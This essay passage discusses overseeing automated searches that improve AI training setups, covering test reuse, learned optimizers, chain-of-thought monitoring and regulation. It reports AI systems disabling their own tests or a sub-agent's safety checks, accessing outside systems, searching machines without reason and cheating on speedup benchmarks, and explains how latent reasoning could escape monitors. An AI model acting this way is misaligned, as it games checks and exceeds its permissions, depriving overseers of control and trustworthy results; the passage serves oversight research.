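Developers can still do a good deal to oversee a search by using each test for only one purpose. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search by Weco AI that tried to improve an AI research agent by rewriting the code around its language model, without changing the model's weights. The agents under test saw a public score for each task, but the search ranked them by a private score on data they never saw. Four outside benchmarks had no influence on the search. Over eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent matched or beat Weco's hand-built research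 agent on all four benchmarks.

The third set of tests mattered because the outer loop used the private scores to plan its next rewrite, so each private evaluation was an adaptive query. Keeping a final test requires little beyond the test itself except discipline, since developers who dislike the result will be tempted to adjust the setup and run it again.

### Reading what a search has found

If tests can't show whether a setup is safe, people may want to examine the setup itself. That is easy for a learning rate but hard for a neural network that trains other networks. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) reverse-engineered four such learned optimizers. Each had been trained for one small task, the largest of which was training a digit-recognition network with 82,250 weights. Each beat three hand-designed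 optimizers that the researchers had tuned for the same task.

A learned optimizer of this kind keeps an internal state, which summarizes the slopes it has seen so far. The researchers froze that state, fed in a range of slopes and plotted how far the optimizer would move a weight in response. Ordinary gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. The learned optimizers' curves differed from this line in ways that people could recognize:

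- When recent slopes had pointed the same way, the whole curve shifted up or down. This is momentum, a standard technique that keeps a weight moving in its recent direction.
- The curve flattened at both ends, so an extreme slope could not cause an extreme change. Engineers call this clipping.
- In two of the four optimizers, the steepness changed over time even with no input, much like a hand-written learning-rate schedule.
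- Large slopes made the curve shallower, which lowered the learning rate. Hand-designed optimizers do this too, but the learned ones did it by a new mechanism.

The researchers also found states at which an optimizer would settle if the slope were zero. Near such a state, they could approximate the network by the textbook formula for momentum:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \beta v + \alpha g$$

Here g is the current slope, v is the motion carried over from earlier steps, β sets how long that motion persists, and α sets the weight of the current slope. In some optimizers, β exactly matched the best value for ordinary momentum on that task.

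This is encouraging for oversight because a search with thousands of free parameters mostly rediscovered techniques that engineers already understood. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues still lacked "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. Their networks also had only one input, the slope, whereas the network in Oh and colleagues' reinforcement-learning rule has several. Even understanding how an optimizer changes weights does little to predict what the trained model will pursue.

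A familiar mechanism can also behave differently in a new setting. In the taxi example, the search chose a learning rate of 0.2 using a 1 km trip. If the training trip is instead 3 km for 9 euros, the fare per kilometre is the same but the slope is nine times as steep. At a rate of 0.2, w then jumps from 0 to 10.8, then to −17.3, and moves further from the right answer, 3, with every step.

Learned optimizers have the same weakness. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) reports that they often become unstable or generalize poorly on tasks unlike those they were trained on, even after training on thousands of tasks at huge expense. Instability wastes a run, but engineers can see it in the loss. They would not see a problem there if a learned optimizer trained models smoothly while making them more likely to learn a proxy goal.

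Even readable code can be hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues call the agents their search found "complex and difficult to interpret", and can't say which parts drive the improvement. One part was a rule meant to avoid choosing candidates with lucky scores. When the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, they found that it had never changed a choice.

A reviewer can remove parts of a candidate one at a time and repeat the evaluation after each removal. Weco's search took about two hours per candidate on average, so checking ten parts would take less than a day. The same procedure would take a great deal of compute if every test required training a large model. For reward functions, it may take fewer resources to restrict the search to forms people can read, and then ask what a learner would do to earn the reward in situations the tests didn't cover. This sacrifices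 some performance whenever the best reward function is one people can't read.

### Guarding what no score measures

People may depend on a property that the outer objective leaves out. The clearest current example is a language model's chain of thought, which monitors can read for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from competing companies and other institutions, calls this opportunity for monitoring "new and fragile".

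*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. A change to the rewards in reinforcement learning could make the text less informative, or developers could adopt an architecture that reasons without text. An automated search over architectures and training procedures could make either change.

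An automated search might improve performance by replacing written reasoning with a form people can't read. When a language model writes out its reasoning, the results from its last layers can return to its first layers only through the words it has chosen. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can carry about 65,000. Feeding this state back directly, which is known as latent reasoning, can pass on far more at each step, but nobody can read the state as text. A latent reasoning model that Shibo Hao and colleagues built in 2024 was more accurate than written reasoning on some logic problems and needed fewer steps, though it did worse on school mathematics.

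Suppose a search includes one design that reasons in readable text and another that reasons in latent states, and ranks them by accuracy and speed. If the latent design wins, a single choice between two options has removed readable reasoning. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the search log would show only that the selected model is faster.

One response is to add readability to the score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure* proposes two inexpensive measures, both obtained by prompting a capable language model. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. These would be useful for noticing a decline. As part of the outer objective, they would have the same problem as any other test, because a search could favour models that write a clear and complete justification after reaching the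 answer in some other way. Requiring a minimum score would be little better, since the searches in Anthropic's study tended to use up whatever loss a check allowed.

Leaving latent reasoning out of the search space is more reliable, because the search then can't select it, however well it would score. But the developer loses whatever speed or ability the excluded designs would have provided, and a competitor may not accept the same limit. Excluding latent reasoning also doesn't stop a changed reward from making the text less honest.

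*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how developers could use a model's written reasoning to argue that it is safe. They would have to keep that reasoning readable during training, or train another model to translate internal reasoning into text. They would also need to test what the model can do without writing anything, because a monitor that reads its written reasoning would miss any harm it can plan silently. The translator would need its own tests, and a search that repeatedly selects for passing them could make them unreliable too.

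A search doesn't always damage the properties it leaves unmeasured. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on a task outside the search, writing faster code for AI chips. They counted a case as cheating if the agent's code showed a speedup in an isolated test but kept too little of it in real training. The cheating rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the search never scored it. Each agent had only 38 cases, so the drop is from about 21 to 12 and its size is uncertain. The private scores may explain the drop, since they favoured agents whose results held up on unseen data. As the Price equation predicts, an unscored property changes according to how it correlates with the score. Developers therefore need to list the properties they rely on and measure each one before and after a search, without using the results to choose the winner.

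### Re-testing when the setup changes

Pope expects alignment methods to keep working when developers change the training setup. If he is right, developers could keep using their existing methods while a search improved the setup. The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found also worked on larger models, which gives him some support, but those models differed mainly in size.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to the model. In *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, Tarre (2026) explains that the persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more opportunities to do things its users didn't want.

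OpenAI then built new tests and a monitoring system, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model started a second coding agent with its safety checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. In another, it found that a resource had disappeared and searched other machines without a good reason.

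This is stronger evidence that tests fail to carry over than that alignment methods do. It also concerns a change in what the model was trained to do, whereas Pope's claim is most specific about optimizers and architectures. That narrower claim could still be true. But developers can't rely on the broad version for a search that changes rewards, the mix of tasks or how long a model works, and a search for capability could benefit from changing all of these.

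The amount of re-testing could therefore depend on what the search has changed. A new learning rate might need only a comparison between two small models. A new reward or form of memory would require training a new model close to the final size and testing it in longer and less familiar situations. Developers will want to skip this because it can mean paying for another large run. Replaying old failures is cheaper and worth doing after every change, but it mainly shows whether those failures have returned. The replays also become part of the search once developers use them to choose the next setup.

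### What to record

Much of this depends on facts that a finished model doesn't reveal, such as how many failed attempts came before it.

| Record | What it would let a reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| Each version of the outer objective, and who approved the change | Whether someone made the test easier or dropped a safety measure |
| Everything the search was free to alter | Whether it could change rewards, data or the form of reasoning |
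| Every run, including those that crashed or that developers discarded | How strongly a pass suggests that the model is aligned |
| Every query to each test, with the answer returned | How much the search has learned about the test |
| Every change to scoring code, and who approved it | Whether an agent has altered its own measurement |

The record of queries could help limit how much information a search gets from a test. A test with 5,000 examples can reveal about 30 bits before its guaranteed margin of error exceeds 5 points. Picking the best of 1,000 models from a fixed list reveals 10 bits. In an adaptive search, each "better" or "not better" answer reveals at most one bit, and an exact score can reveal up to 12. For a test with 607 tasks, the margin exceeds 5 points after a single query.

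Weco's search shows why changes to scoring code belong in the log. One task's hidden scoring program crashed on every case whenever a single case failed, and the search patched the agent to prevent this. The patch was a repair, and Srikanth and colleagues remark that the search could have exploited the fault instead. But it affected the measurement that decided which agents survived. A person should approve such a change even when it is an improvement, because the next one might resemble the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that disabled part of its own test.

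Keeping these records costs little compared with training. Text logs take almost no space. Storing every trained model takes more, but even if all 1,601 models in Anthropic's study had 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each, they would fit in about 22 terabytes. Reviewers' time is scarcer than storage. Developers will also worry about secrecy, because a full record of failed experiments would be very useful to a competitor.

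### Whether current rules reach the search

Most existing rules start from a particular model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

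Parts of these rules do apply during development. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires companies to protect a model against theft and unauthorized release throughout its lifecycle. The AI Act also requires technical documentation of the main design choices and the reasons for them. If a design was chosen by automated search, the only true reason may be that it scored best.

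The many small models that a search trains and discards are harder to cover. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* mentions an exception for models used only for research or testing before release. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At a plausible 4 × 10^14 operations per second, all 1,601 half-hour runs in Anthropic's study would total about 10^21 operations, nearly 10,000 times below that threshold. But a developer could later use the winning setup to train a model far above it.

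Company rules can be broader than legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, uses legal thresholds for computing power, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Under the April 2025 version of the latter, a model reached the "high" level for AI self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

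Both thresholds measure how well an AI can do research, which makes sense if the main worry is rapid progress. They would cover some automated researchers but not a simple program that searches over reward functions, because such a program has no research ability to measure. Oversight of such a search would need a different trigger, such as whether the search can change what models are rewarded for.

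OpenAI's recent measures come closer to overseeing the search itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing, the company began tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. According to SmarterX, OpenAI was expanding its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

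OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November its frontier training ran without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These controls apply during the search, while an automated researcher is working. They limit what an agent can do to other systems, but a search can select a bad reward without leaving its sandbox. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. That review covers the model, and it would also cover the search if each safety case had to include the discarded runs and the number of times the search used each test.

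In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine *Reason*. Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI, and the ban's effect on automated search would depend on how the law defined it. A ban on every program that improves an AI system would prohibit the tuning of learning rates that engineers have done for years, while a ban only on AI agents that do research would permit a simple search over reward functions, the kind of search that most resembles evolution.
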